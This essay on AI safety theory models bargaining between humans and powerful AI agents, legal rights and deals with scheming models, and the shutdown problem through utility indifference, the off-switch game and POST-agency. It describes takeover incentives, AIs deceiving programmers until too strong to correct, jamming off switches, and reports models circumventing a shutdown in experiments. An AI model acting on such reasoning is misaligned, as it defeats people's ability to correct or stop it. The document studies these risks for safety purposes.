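The gap between the two limits is $d$, the resources that war would destroy. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) give an example in which each side has an even chance of winning and war destroys 20 percent of the resources. Each side then expects to get 40 percent by fighting, which leaves 20 percent to bargain over.

So there is a peace that both sides prefer to war, even when one of them is a paperclip maximizer. But people may get little from it. They would keep between 9 and 19 percent in the first example, and at most 11 percent if the maximizer's chance of winning rose to 99 percent.

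The agent would demand a smaller share if it valued each extra bit of resources less than the one before. Forethought's *Project Ideas* lists such diminishing returns among the traits that would make an AI better for others. But mildly diminishing returns don't reduce the demand much. An agent whose utility is the square root of its share would still demand 73 percent, while one whose utility is the tenth root would demand 31 percent.

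The collector is different because 1 percent of the resources satisfies it completely. It therefore prefers a deal that guarantees that 1 percent to a fight that gives it a 90 percent chance of getting what it wants.

No deal is perfectly secure, and the collector can always use more resources to make its success slightly more likely. If it would lose everything when the deal failed, it should accept only if it thinks the deal is more than 90 percent reliable. A stronger collector, with a 99.9 percent chance of winning, would want 99.9 percent reliability. A deal is even harder to keep secure if it has to last. To have a 90 percent chance of surviving for a century, its risk of collapse must be only about 0.1 percent a year.

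An agent that cares about the very long run will compare that risk with the risks of ruling alone. Suppose the collector wants its paperclips to stay safe for as many years as possible. A deal with a 0.1 percent annual risk gives it an expected 1,000 years. If conquest would cut the annual risk to 0.01 percent, it can expect 9,000 years, even with a one in ten chance of losing the war. So even if it wants few resources, it has a motive to take over unless people can make the deal almost as safe as ruling alone.

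Others could make a deal more attractive to the collector by giving it 3 percent instead of 1 and letting it build a better vault. It would also help if the collector could still defend itself after a betrayal. If it had an even chance of saving the paperclips after a broken deal, the deal would need to be only 80 percent reliable, down from 90 percent in the original example. The collector would also have a reason to avoid war, since fighting might damage the paperclips even if it won.

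### Four conditions

Limited demands matter most when power is shifting. Suppose people would win a war today with probability 0.9, but in ten years the AI would win with that probability. A maximizer will demand at least 81 percent in ten years, leaving people no more than 19, but people can expect 81 percent if they attack now. Salib and Goldstein call this danger the "Thucydides Trap", after the historian who blamed the Peloponnesian War on Sparta's fear of a rising Athens. The maximizer could promise not to use its future strength, but nothing would force it to keep the promise. A collector in a safe vault would want about as little in ten years as it does now, so people who were sure of its goal would have less reason to strike first.

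Where demands are large, peace depends on a balance of power. The two sides needn't be equally strong, because people can also make war more destructive. If a war would destroy half of all resources instead of a tenth, the smallest share the maximizer would accept for peace would fall from 81 to 45 percent. Salib and Goldstein suggest a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips in an emergency, which might hurt AIs much more than people. The same threat would hardly deter the collector, which needs only a small part of whatever remains.

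The two sides must also be able to check each other's strength and conduct. If the AI believes it would win with probability 0.95 and people believe they would win with probability 0.2, the AI demands 85.5 percent and people demand 18 percent. These demands total 103.5 percent, so the two sides fight, even though at least one of them must be wrong about its chances. Salib and Goldstein oppose broad privacy rights for AIs partly for this reason.

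Finally, they need a shared way to settle disputes. If a thief stole one of the collector's paperclips, the collector would have to find out whether people had broken the deal. An agent that treated every accident as an attack wouldn't stay at peace for long, however modest its demands.

The collector seems the easiest of the strong agents to live with, but a court couldn't compensate it for losing a paperclip, because it wants a thousand particular ones. The maximizer would accept any paperclips as compensation, but others can live with it only while they are strong enough to inflict heavy losses on it in a war. The same condition applies to the resource agent. An agent that values only expansion would be worse than either, since it wouldn't regard those losses as a waste.

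People could easily live alongside the self-dulling agent. They could help it get what it wanted, and it would then be no threat to anyone. The future-Tuesday agent demands little, but agreements with it would be hard to rely on, because a court would have to decide whether Monday's agent or Tuesday's had the right to sign. People can't deter the shutdown-indifferent agent by threatening to switch it off. That doesn't matter while they can actually switch it off, but if they lost that ability, they would have to threaten its task instead.

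### Contracts with machines

Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, think the law could supply some of these conditions. At present an AI is its owner's property. If a company's AI shares 40 percent of the company's goals, the company will want to replace it with one that shares 80 percent, and the courts and police will support the company. A capable AI would foresee this. Their paper models the situation as a game in which people and AIs each choose to attack or ignore the other. An attack on an AI includes switching it off, retraining it or controlling it completely. The AI's payoff comes first in each cell.

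| | People attack | People ignore |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| AI ignores | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

The AI and people each do better by attacking, whatever the other does. Both therefore attack and get a payoff of 1,000 each, although they would have got 3,000 each if they had ignored one another. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Threatening the AI with punishment wouldn't help, because it already expects people to destroy it or rewrite its goals.

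One remedy is to give AIs a right not to be deleted or reprogrammed. People could still make an AI work for them, but the law would make them treat it somewhat better. In one version of the model, the AI gets 1,500 from obeying and people keep 3,500. The AI prefers that to the 1,000 it would get by rebelling. But this peace is fragile. Suppose a surprise attack is worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, which makes war less attractive. People must still give the AI more than 1,000 to make it obey, which leaves them with less than 2,999. They would rather ignore the AI and have 3,000, but then it attacks. The AI also has reason to doubt the promise of better treatment, because every improvement leaves people with less.

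Salib and Goldstein propose different rights: to make contracts, to own property and to sue for harm. Companies already have all three. An AI could then agree to design a vaccine in exchange for computing time to use for its own goal. A court could enforce that contract, but not an agreement not to destroy humanity, because a breach would leave nobody to sue. In the model, each exchange is worth 3 to each side, and the two sides can always make another. After 1,667 exchanges, each side has more than the 5,000 it could have won by attacking.

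That calculation treats a distant exchange as equal to one today. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting the future would, in general, just mean that more exchanges were necessary, but this is true only if the agents are very patient. If each exchange counts $\delta$ times as much as the one before, trading forever is worth $3/(1-\delta)$, which reaches 5,000 only if $\delta$ is at least 0.9994. If $\delta$ is 0.999, trading forever is worth 3,000, so no number of exchanges is enough. A small chance that the relationship will end after each exchange has the same effect. The numbers are only illustrative, and trade might grow fast enough to make up for discounting. Still, the argument works only if both sides expect a long and profitable future together.

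Trust is a further problem. If the AI expects people to attack, it still does better to attack than to trade, by 1,000 to 0. Suppose peaceful trade is worth $V$ to each side. An agent that thinks the other will trade with probability $q$ should do so too if

$$qV \ge 5{,}000q + 1{,}000(1-q), \quad \text{that is, if } q \ge \frac{1{,}000}{V-4{,}000}$$

If trade is worth 5,100, each side must be 91 percent sure that the other will trade, but if it is worth 14,000, 10 percent is enough. Salib and Goldstein think legal rights would help by showing AIs that people intend to trade. They would withhold rights to self-improvement and unlimited copying because these could upset the balance of power, and they would add duties, such as keeping records of how an AI uses its computing power.

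They also cite evidence that trade makes people more peaceful. In one randomized trial, Israelis who had the chance to trade a portfolio of Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. But Israelis and Palestinians can each do work that the other values, while a superintelligence may not need anything that people can do.

### Would a much stronger AI bother to trade?

An AI that could defeat humanity at no risk, and do every job itself at no cost, would have no reason to trade. Salib and Goldstein accept this, and write that giving or refusing rights to such a system makes no difference: "We are dead either way." But they argue that an AI would have to be extremely powerful to be in this position, since being better than people at everything isn't enough.

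Their reason is comparative advantage. A lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could do her own taxes in half an hour, at a cost of $500 in lost work. An accountant needs an hour but charges $300, so the lawyer hires the accountant despite being faster. Likewise, an AI that wanted to discover prime numbers might hire people to look after its servers so it could use all its computing power on primes. This works if the AI is short of computing power, because people don't need advanced chips to live. But if it is short of energy, it will want the energy that keeps people alive.

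An unlimited goal makes that second case likely eventually, because chips and people both need matter and energy. A paperclip maximizer might employ people for a long time while it built its factories, but eventually the scarce resource would be metal and the land above it. Trade can benefit a stronger party because of comparative advantage, but that doesn't give the stronger party a reason to leave the weaker one enough to live on.

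*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* is more optimistic. It grants that an AI may care nothing for people and be too strong for any government to punish, and asks whether such an AI would take everything. If several such AIs controlled different areas, people could move away from the greediest, so each might take less in order to keep its population. If there were only one AI, it would own the only tax base. Suppose it can take everything worth having now, $S$, and only a little, $s$, in each later period, because people who have lost everything produce less. Or it can take a moderate tax $T$ every time. A tax is at least as good if

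$$\frac{T}{1-\delta} \ge S + \frac{\delta s}{1-\delta}$$

With $S = 100$, $T = 30$ and $s = 5$, the AI prefers to tax if $\delta$ is at least 0.74. A machine with no natural lifespan might easily be that patient. The paper warns that making an AI short-sighted to make it safer could encourage it to take everything at once.

In the paper's bleakest case, the AI has only one opportunity to take anything. People could then produce just enough to live on, so that stealing wasn't worth the trouble, and offer to produce more if the AI paid in advance. The worst outcome therefore requires that people can't punish the AI or leave, and that the AI is impatient.

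These replies work better against the idea that strong agents always plunder than against the danger from a maximizer. The AI in the model can trade, tax or steal, but it can't replace people with machines that produce more. A patient maximizer would have good reason to invest in such machines, and once it had them, it would lose nothing by ending the arrangement. Refusing to work would also give people little leverage over an AI that wanted the ground under their mine. Even if the model is right, the result may be grim. The paper applies the same reasoning to an AI that enslaves people and keeps them well enough to work, so they would survive without directing their own lives.

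### Deals with weaker systems

If a very powerful AI has little reason to make a deal, people should try to make deals earlier. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* imagines a company in March 2028 that has automated its software engineering and can't tell whether its latest model is scheming, or secretly working against its developers. The proposal is to pay such a model to reveal its goals and cooperate. An AI that could take over would probably refuse, but *Making deals with early schemers* argues that a weaker one may have no better option. Similarly, in the bargaining example, even a maximizer should settle for 1.8 percent of the resources if it has a 2 percent chance of winning a war that destroys a tenth of them.

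The AI would have to believe that people would keep their promises. If it thinks there is a 10 percent chance that they will, it will value an offer of 20 percent of the resources at 2 percent. In *Notes on cooperating with unaligned AIs*, Lukas Finnveden considers whether cooperation could reduce the risk of a takeover. People could give AIs some things they want immediately and promise to help with harmless goals later. One response is that companies can't come close to guaranteeing long-term promises, since nobody knows which of them will have any power by then, and that empty promises might make human promises in general less credible.

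People have the opposite worry, that the AI will take the payment and go on scheming. *Let's compensate misaligned AIs that help us prevent AI takeover*, which is deliberately one-sided to provoke disagreement, suggests paying after AI has transformed the world. By then people could easily check which AIs had cooperated, and could afford to be very generous. Paying later solves the problem of checking for people but makes it worse for the AI, which has to do its part first and wait. *Agenda*, a proposal for trading with partly misaligned AIs, argues that people currently lack the infrastructure for such deals and should build it.

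Some developers have begun to make modest promises about their models. In November 2025, Anthropic committed to keeping the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists, and to interviewing models about their preferences before retiring them. It did not commit to acting on those preferences. A model whose only goal was to avoid deletion would gain something from this, but only while Anthropic survived and kept its word.

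It isn't clear that present models would respond to an offer. In Zhou and Ackerman's experiment, models worked no harder when a prize would fund an outcome they had ranked highly. But models needn't be conscious to make deals. In Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?*, Alexa Pan of Redwood Research says the only prerequisite is that AIs "act like they're able to make deals". If AIs turned out to matter morally, she adds, people would have a further reason to give them some of what they want.

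### May people impose their values on other minds?

The economist Robin Hanson accuses people who worry about AI of treating AIs as alien "others" and of wanting too much control over the values that shape the future. Future humans may also have values unlike ours, and we don't usually think this entitles us to control them. In his essay series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith finds some of this criticism implausible but thinks it points to a real discomfort.

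Carlsmith starts from Yudkowsky's claim that value is fragile. If an AI with immense power had nearly all human values but lacked boredom, it might fill the future with endless repetitions of one perfect experience, which Yudkowsky considers worthless. But some of Carlsmith's friends would be content with that future. If a small difference in values is enough to ruin everything, these friends are paperclip maximizers by Yudkowsky's standard. The same problem arises between a utilitarian who wants as much happiness as possible and one who wants only to remove suffering. They are very similar people, but if each could remake the universe, the first would fill it with bliss and the second might leave it empty.

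Taken far enough, this reasoning implies that a person should trust nobody but herself, and not even her future self if a good book might change her values. Carlsmith doesn't accept that conclusion. He thinks many people would create a much better universe than one full of paperclips, and he is wary of judging any agent by how much we would like the universe after it had optimized everything.

People don't apply that test to their neighbours, because their neighbours will never control the universe. People with different values have been able to tolerate each other because nobody could act on their values without limit. Hanson's criticism is therefore a good reason to look for limits on power before insisting that every new mind share our values. But it doesn't justify giving a maximizer unlimited power, just as respect for other people doesn't justify making one of them dictator.

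"Imposing values" also covers several different acts. People who stop a maximizer from dismantling a city aren't forcing it to share their tastes, and they would stop a human who tried the same thing. Choosing the goals of a machine that doesn't exist yet overrides no one, and if designers left the choice to chance, the machine would still end up with goals it hadn't chosen. Retraining a peaceful paperclip collector because its goal seems silly is harder to defend. If the collector is a moral patient, a being whose life can go well or badly in a way that matters morally, it has grounds to complain. Salib and Goldstein point out that philosophers disagree about what makes something a moral patient and that the science of consciousness is at an early stage. That uncertainty is a reason to be careful about retraining a harmless agent, but only a weak reason to spare a dangerous one.

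Even if people are entitled to impose their values on a superintelligence, they may lack the concepts to do it well. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer imagines ants who have somehow made humans serve them. He asks what success would look like by the ants' own standards, and tells a series of stories in which the attempt goes wrong. He takes no side on whether a superintelligent AI should be free.

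In one story, the humans loyally build bridges and spear anteaters but never study disease, so they can only watch when colonies start to die. In another, they get satisfaction from killing anteaters, so they farm them and release them beside the nests. The ants couldn't have forbidden this, because they have no concept of a farm. When the humans are allowed to do only what ants can recognize, they lead infected ants away from the nest but can't use a fungicide. In a later story, a council tries to work out what ants would want if they understood physics and, after some controversy, sends a few ants off at nearly the speed of light.

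Conitzer's stories concern ants who want humans to work for them. Ants who only tolerated humans could let them do whatever they liked, provided that the nests stayed safe. One of his stories comes close to this. Humans may not alter the sacred Ant Hill, but they may do as they see fit elsewhere, and they cover Mars with laboratories. However, they do it all to protect the ants. If a human wanted the laboratories for some other purpose, the ants would have to trust that human to leave the nests alone. The ants could inspect their own nest every day and find nothing wrong, without knowing what was happening in the laboratories or whether it would one day reach them.

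## When could such a system be corrected?

An agent that protects its final goal will protect it even from people who want to fix a mistake in it. Suppose programmers meant to build a machine that makes useful office supplies and accidentally built a paperclip maximizer. The machine may come to understand exactly what they meant, but it judges the repair by its present goal, and the repair would mean fewer paperclips. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) point out in *Corrigibility* that such a machine has a reason to deceive its programmers, for example by making good office supplies until it is too powerful to correct.

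Their paper sets four requirements for a corrigible agent.

1. It tolerates, and preferably helps with, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It doesn't try to manipulate or deceive them.
3. It tends to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons when they break, or at least tells the programmers.
4. It preserves their ability to correct it as it changes itself, and it builds new agents only if those are corrigible too.

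Adding penalties to a bad goal doesn't meet these requirements. A maximizer that loses points for deception still gains by misleading its programmers, so it has a reason to look for ways to mislead them that the definition of "deception" doesn't cover. Soares and colleagues compare this to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns bread. They want an agent that has no reason to resist correction.

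"Corrigibility" (Soares et al., 2015) studies the simplest kind of correction, a shutdown button. The agent should shut down when someone presses the button, but it should neither prevent anyone from pressing it nor cause them to. It should also build only successors that obey the button, and otherwise do its normal job. None of the designs the paper examines meets all of these requirements.

### Compensation for shutdown

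The obvious design gives the agent one utility function, $U_N$, for normal work and another, $U_S$, that rewards shutting down once someone has pressed the button. Suppose a maximizer gets one point per paperclip and expects to make 1,000 if nobody presses. After a press, it gets 1 point for shutting down and 0 for carrying on. If there is an even chance of a press, its expected score for leaving the button alone is 0.5 × 1,000 + 0.5 × 1 = 500.5. If jamming the button means making 100 fewer paperclips, its expected score for doing so is 900, so it jams the button. Raising the reward for shutdown to 5,000 doesn't help, because the agent would then score higher if someone pressed the button. If it couldn't press the button itself, it might do harm on purpose to make people press it.

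Utility indifference removes both incentives by making the two outcomes equally good. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagined a guard with a finger on a detonator and an AI that doesn't care whether the explosives go off. If that AI turned against people, it wouldn't bother to seize the detonator first. In the version that Soares and colleagues study, the agent's utility after a press is $U_S + f(a)$, where $a$ is what the agent did beforehand and

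$$f(a) = E[U_N \mid \text{no press}; a] - E[U_S \mid \text{press}; a]$$

The first term makes up for the paperclips the agent would have made, and the second subtracts what it expects to gain from a press. In the example, $f$ is 1,000 − 1 = 999. Leaving the button alone is now worth 1,000 whether or not anyone presses it, and jamming it is still worth 900. After a press, the agent gets 1 + 999 = 1,000 for shutting down and 0 + 999 = 999 for carrying on, so it shuts down.

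Unfortunately, the agent also gets compensation for damage that people would want it to avoid. Suppose it is writing software for a fleet of construction machines. The agent will make 999 paperclips if the machines obey the shutdown button and 1,000 if they don't. But if they don't, pressing the button would leave them running out of control, an outcome with a $U_S$ value of minus a million. The compensation rises by just enough to cancel that loss, so the agent values the dangerous machines at 1,000 and the safe ones at 999. It therefore chooses the dangerous machines for the sake of one more paperclip.

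The design also rewards the agent for arranging to have its button pressed after bad luck. Suppose the agent will get 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. Just watching the coin is worth 5 points on average. But the agent could build a small arm that presses its button after tails. The button then stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so the compensation for a press is based on 10 points, and the plan is worth 10. The agent therefore builds the arm, as though pressing the button after bad luck could prevent the bad luck. Arbital's *Utility indifference* finds the same fault in a related design that treats the chance of a press as fixed at 25 percent. That agent would buy a lottery ticket, commit itself to pressing the button if the ticket lost, and behave as if it had a 75 percent chance of winning.

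Some simple learning programs ignore interruptions without any compensation. Q-learning, a standard method of reinforcement learning, values a situation by the best next step available from it, so an interruption doesn't make the situation look worse. A similar method called Sarsa uses the step the program actually took, and it can learn to avoid places where people interrupt it. As Arbital notes, this analysis, by Laurent Orseau and Armstrong, assumes an agent that can't modify itself. So it doesn't show whether a superintelligence would keep a learning method that ignores interruptions.

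### The off-switch game

Designers could give an agent a reason to want people's decisions instead of making it indifferent to them. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that wants whatever is best for a human but isn't sure what that is. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait, giving the human a chance to switch it off.

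Suppose the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, and switching off is worth 0. If the human knows which case is real, she will allow the good action and stop the bad one, so waiting for her decision has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. Leaving its off switch working and waiting is therefore worth 4 more to the robot than acting at once.

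People make mistakes, however. If the action is good with probability $p$ and the human makes the wrong decision with probability $e$, then

$$\text{acting} = 10(2p-1), \qquad \text{waiting} = 10(p-e)$$

Waiting is better than acting only if $e$ is less than $1-p$, so the human has to be wrong less often than the robot would be acting alone. In the example, she can be wrong up to 40 percent of the time. If the robot is 99 percent sure that the action is good, she can be wrong only 1 percent of the time. That may be reasonable, since a self-driving car shouldn't obey a toddler who presses the stop button. But it also means that a robot that learns a great deal about people, or wrongly thinks it has, will lose its reason to defer.

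A paperclip maximizer never had that reason. Suppose its plan would make 10 paperclips and people would allow the plan with probability $q$. Acting immediately is worth 10, and waiting for their decision is worth $10q$, which can't be more than 10. Whether people like the plan doesn't affect how many paperclips it would make, so the maximizer sees their control of the switch only as a risk. It might value the advice of an engineer who knew that the plan would fail, but it could take her advice without leaving her able to switch it off.

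*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly proves that, when humans are fallible, a robot will leave its switch alone only if it is somewhat uncertain about what they want. Uncertainty may not be enough, though. Soares and colleagues imagine a machine whose goal is to maximize everyone's inner satisfaction, and whose programmers expect to correct it by telling it when they are dissatisfied. The machine would try to learn whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more. But it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people, because it was never uncertain about *how* to find out what was good.

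### Preferences between equally long lives

The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proved three theorems about why ordinary goals make shutdown difficult. One concerns an agent that can prevent its shutdown button from being pressed, cause it to be pressed, or leave it alone. The theorem relies on assumptions that seem harmless. The agent's preferences are consistent and don't depend on which other options are available, it likes better outcomes to be more probable, and it plans ahead by predicting its own later choices. It also doesn't care in itself whether it has tampered with the button. Such an agent will reliably prevent the press if it prefers what it expects to happen without one, and will cause the press if it prefers what it expects to happen after one.

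Another of the theorems makes it unlikely that an agent will have no preference either way, as designers might hope. If an agent's preferences are complete, any lack of preference between two outcomes is fragile. For example, if it has no preference between a short life and a long one, one more paperclip in either life would make it prefer that one. *The Law of Stop* (2026) identifies a trade-off in these results. An agent is more useful if it is patient and can tell good options from slightly better ones, but both qualities can strengthen its incentive to tamper with the button.

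*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley 2025) proposes giving up complete preferences. POST stands for "preferences only between same-length trajectories", where a trajectory is roughly a possible life of the agent. A POST-agent that likes paperclips prefers a ten-year life with more paperclips to a ten-year life with fewer. It has no preference between a one-year life and a ten-year life, however many paperclips either contains, and by this Thornley means that it chooses between them at random. People can be a little like this. Someone might choose at random between pistachio and mint ice cream, and also between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, but always choose mint with chips over plain mint.

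He proves that POST, together with some other conditions, produces an agent that maximizes expected utility but ignores the chances of running for different lengths of time. The agent behaves as if it could not affect when people switch it off, so if it valued paperclips, it would not give up five of them to block its off switch.

| | Paperclips if switched off early | Paperclips if it runs on | Chance of running on | Average |
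|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the switch alone | 100 | 1,000 | 50% | 550 |
| Block the switch | 95 | 995 | 90% | 905 |

An ordinary maximizer compares 550 with 905 and blocks the switch. A POST-agent compares 100 with 95 and 1,000 with 995, so it leaves the switch alone. This protection therefore works even if the agent's other values are terrible. Thornley recommends it for that reason as a third line of defence, in case developers fail both to make an AI want what they want and to make it reliably dislike resisting shutdown.

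The protection works only if resisting shutdown takes effort or resources. If blocking the switch took neither, the agent would be indifferent and might do it by chance. If the switch contained good steel, the agent would melt it down, because that would yield more paperclips however long it ran. Thornley would presumably reply that resistance nearly always takes effort in practice. That seems likely for an agent that would have to outwit its overseers, but less likely for one that had been put in charge of its own power supply.

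*Towards shutdownable agents* (Cullen et al., 2026) tested whether training can produce this pattern. The researchers had an agent play the same situation 32 times and cut its reward each time it chose a run length it had already chosen. The agent couldn't see its earlier choices, so its best strategy was to choose a length at random and then score as high as it could within that length. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on 2,048 written scenarios and tested them on 500 scenarios of a kind the models hadn't seen. In the test scenarios, a model could make a longer run more likely by accepting a lower score for a run of any given length.

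| | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of influencing shutdown | 62.0% | 29.7% | 41.8% | 22.7% |
| Scenarios where that was the likeliest choice | 59.4% | 0.6% | 53.0% | 0.0% |

The training worked, but how well depends on how the model picks its answers. If it always gives the most likely one, it will almost never interfere. If it picks at random and has a 29.7 percent chance of interfering each time, it has about a 97 percent chance of interfering at least once in ten independent opportunities. Llama also learned a slightly different rule from the one Cullen and colleagues intended. It became reluctant to influence shutdown even when doing so would improve its score however long the run lasted. That mistake is on the safe side, but it shows that a model can learn an altered version of a simple rule. The models were also choosing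 between labelled options in a text, and neither had a project of its own that shutdown would have ended.

### Is resistance to be expected?

Thorstad's *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, from June 2026, argues that the case for expecting dangerous resistance is much weaker than this work suggests. He acknowledges that some AI systems have resisted shutdown. In the most thorough experiment he discusses, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of maths problems and announced partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, all from 2025, got round the shutdown 88 to 95 percent of the time. Asking the models to allow the shutdown reduced the rate to 2 percent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. When researchers at Google DeepMind told three leading models exactly how to comply, none resisted.

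Thorstad attributes this mostly to confusion about instructions and points out that no serious harm was at stake. That is a fair reading, because the models were finishing an assigned task, which is different from protecting a goal that nobody wanted them to have.

Thorstad objects to Thornley's first theorem because it leaves out the request to shut down. His dog would rather eat something it has found in the street, but drops it when told to. An agent that cares about people will likewise take a request to shut down seriously, because the request is evidence that carrying on might be catastrophic. Someone who expects the agent to resist therefore has to assume that it is badly confused about human preferences or hardly cares about them, and Thorstad thinks this assumption needs its own defence.

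Thorstad is right that it does, but a paperclip maximizer satisfies the assumption by definition. It would infer from a shutdown request that people are unhappy and that someone may soon try to switch it off, and only the second would matter to it. So Thorstad's argument gives us reason to doubt that developers will build such an agent, but hardly any reason to think it would cooperate if they did.

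Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar give another argument that an AI would resist shutdown. They assume that training leaves an AI equally likely to have any of the goals that fit its training, however differently those goals would make it behave in new situations. If so, only a few of these goals would lead it to accept shutdown in a situation it had never met. Thorstad replies that AI systems generalize better than this, and that a model that has learned not to steal garden snakes, for example, is unlikely to steal an albino one.

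He also thinks that the remedy sacrifices a lot of reward. In a simple game where an agent can collect a coin worth 2 in a short run or one worth 4 in a longer run, an ordinary agent prolongs the game and gets 4. A POST-agent chooses the length at random and gets 3 on average. If the second coin were worth 400, the POST-agent would average 201 instead of 400. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of usefulness ignores this loss. It is hard to see how they could avoid the loss entirely, because they are trying not to build an agent that will prolong its own life to collect more coins.

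### Protective values can wear away too

No ordinary person is indifferent between a one-year life and a ten-year life regardless of what happens in each. Indifference to shutdown is therefore a non-standard value, and whatever erodes other strange goals may erode it too. An agent that comes to think of itself as thousands of copies may no longer apply its indifference as its designers intended. Later training on unrelated work could disrupt that indifference, as narrow training has disrupted the values of present models. In a competition, an agent that lets people switch it off may lose to one that doesn't, and the coins a POST-agent fails to collect put it at a competitive disadvantage.

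Self-modification is the most delicate case. If programmers add shutdown code to an agent without changing its goal of making paperclips, the agent has a reason to delete the code, as Arbital explains, because being shut down would mean fewer paperclips. Indifference to shutdown has to be part of the goal itself. Armstrong thought that an agent with such a goal would normally replace its utility function only with another indifferent one, but he warned that this isn't automatic, for example if another agent threatens to destroy every AI with an indifferent goal. He advised great care with any AI that improves itself.

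A paperclip maximizer has a reason to protect its goal, but an agent compensated to make it indifferent to shutdown has no reason to protect that indifference. It wouldn't give up one paperclip to make sure its successors can be shut down. This difference is discouraging because, if accidents are equally likely to damage both kinds of value, the maximizer will try to repair the damage while the indifferent agent lets it happen.

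People can do some of the repairs instead. Cullen and colleagues concede that POST doesn't by itself stop an agent from building helpers that resist shutdown. But the easiest way for software to make a helper is to copy itself, and an exact copy would be just as neutral. A POST-agent also wouldn't give anything up to hide what it was doing in order to postpone shutdown, so its overseers would have a good chance of noticing. An indifferent agent therefore needs supervision, but it has less reason than a maximizer to obstruct its overseers.

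Incomplete preferences may not last, because they can lead an agent to make bad trades. An agent that chooses at random between pistachio and either kind of mint might swap mint with chocolate chips for pistachio, then pistachio for plain mint, which it likes less than what it started with. To avoid such losses, it might complete its preferences and so stop being neutral about shutdown. Thornley answers that it could instead make a plan and stick to it, for example by refusing any swap that would leave it with something worse than it began with. Some philosophers consider this irrational, but he only needs it to be possible. The agent might still complete its preferences instead, so designers would have to train it to stick to a plan.

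In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) suggest giving an AI an even stranger protective value, the final goal of being shut down. If such an AI escaped human control, it would shut itself down. Like the self-dulling agent's goal, its goal would have little time to drift. The danger, as Soares and colleagues described, is that an AI that can't shut itself down might manipulate or frighten people into doing it. Goldstein and Robinson think this problem is not so serious.

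### Against the grain

Some researchers suspect that these difficulties have a common cause. They think a capable mind that pursues goals naturally removes obstacles to them, and that willingness to accept correction will always be an obstacle to some goal. If they are right, it is hard to design an agent that is both determined and obedient, because its determination will tend to undermine its obedience.

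In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith takes this worry seriously but thinks much of the literature has misjudged where corrigibility could come from. He is replying to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that training will give AIs a tangle of alien drives and that this will be fatal. Carlsmith finds it quite plausible that AIs will have alien drives, but he argues that such an AI can still be safe if it is also firmly disposed to reject certain *actions*, whatever results it wants.

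Someone with a rule against lying may refuse to lie today even though she knows that refusing will lead her to tell five lies next week. She is following a rule, not trying to minimize the number of lies that she or anyone else tells. An AI could follow instructions in the same way. Told to shut down, it would check whether resisting is compatible with its instructions, find that it isn't, and comply, even though it will follow no instructions afterwards. The argument that agents preserve their goals assumes an agent that ranks its options by how well they would serve its goal in the future. This AI doesn't rank them that way, at least when deciding whether to accept correction, so the argument doesn't apply.

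This also changes how exact the AI's values need to be. Suppose training produces an AI that cares about "schmonesty", which matches honesty in every ordinary case but not in some peculiar ones. If the AI were trying to fill the universe with schmonesty, the small difference might become enormous. If it only uses schmonesty to rule out actions, the difference matters only when one of the peculiar cases comes up, and even then the result may be merely odd. Carlsmith compares this to the difference between recognizing a cat in an unfamiliar photograph and drawing the most catlike image possible. A computer can do the first reliably even if what it classifies as a cat doesn't quite match what we do.

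But people will also want AIs that work hard for distant results, such as making a company profitable over ten years. A determined agent will then keep looking for ways around its own rules, and may find a way to seize power that breaks none of them. A rule can also have too little weight. Suppose an AI assigns a value of 1,000 to successfully seizing power and −50 to breaking its rule. It will obey the rule when its chance of success is 4 percent, because the expected gain is only 40, but not when the chance is 6 percent and the expected gain is 60. The rule would fail simply because the AI had become more capable. An infinite weight would prevent this, but an AI that could never accept any risk of breaking a rule might be unable to do anything.

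Carlsmith's account seems the more useful guide to AIs of moderate ability, which are his main concern. Nobody has shown that slightly wrong rules about actions lead to disaster as readily as slightly wrong goals might, and present systems often apply what they have learned sensibly in new situations. He is much less comfortable about a superintelligence with many easy ways to take over. He calls it "extremely dangerous" to rely on smarter-than-human AIs turning down power when they have strange drives, and wants AIs of moderate ability to help people find an alternative before anyone has to try it.

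### Correction without the agent's consent

All these designs aim to produce an agent that accepts correction. People can also correct an agent that doesn't, if they control its weights and the machines it runs on. They can decline to release it, restrict what it may do, retrain it or delete it. Developers can take these steps even with a paperclip maximizer, as with any other program on their own computers, as long as it can't stop them.

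Suppose a company cancels the release of a new model because internal tests show that the model doesn't reliably stay within the limits set for its work. The company can do this without the model's cooperation, so the cancellation isn't evidence that the model would accept correction. It also isn't evidence that the model has a strange final goal, because an agent can exceed its authority by misunderstanding the limits or being too eager to finish a task. Even an agent that is completely indifferent to being shut down might do so.

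Shelving a model also leaves its values unchanged. It prevents harm from public use and gives the developer time, but the fault remains until someone retrains or abandons the model. Retraining may remove a bad disposition or only its visible signs, and a model that understood the tests would have a reason to hide what was left. This kind of correction therefore depends on people finding the fault while they still have control.

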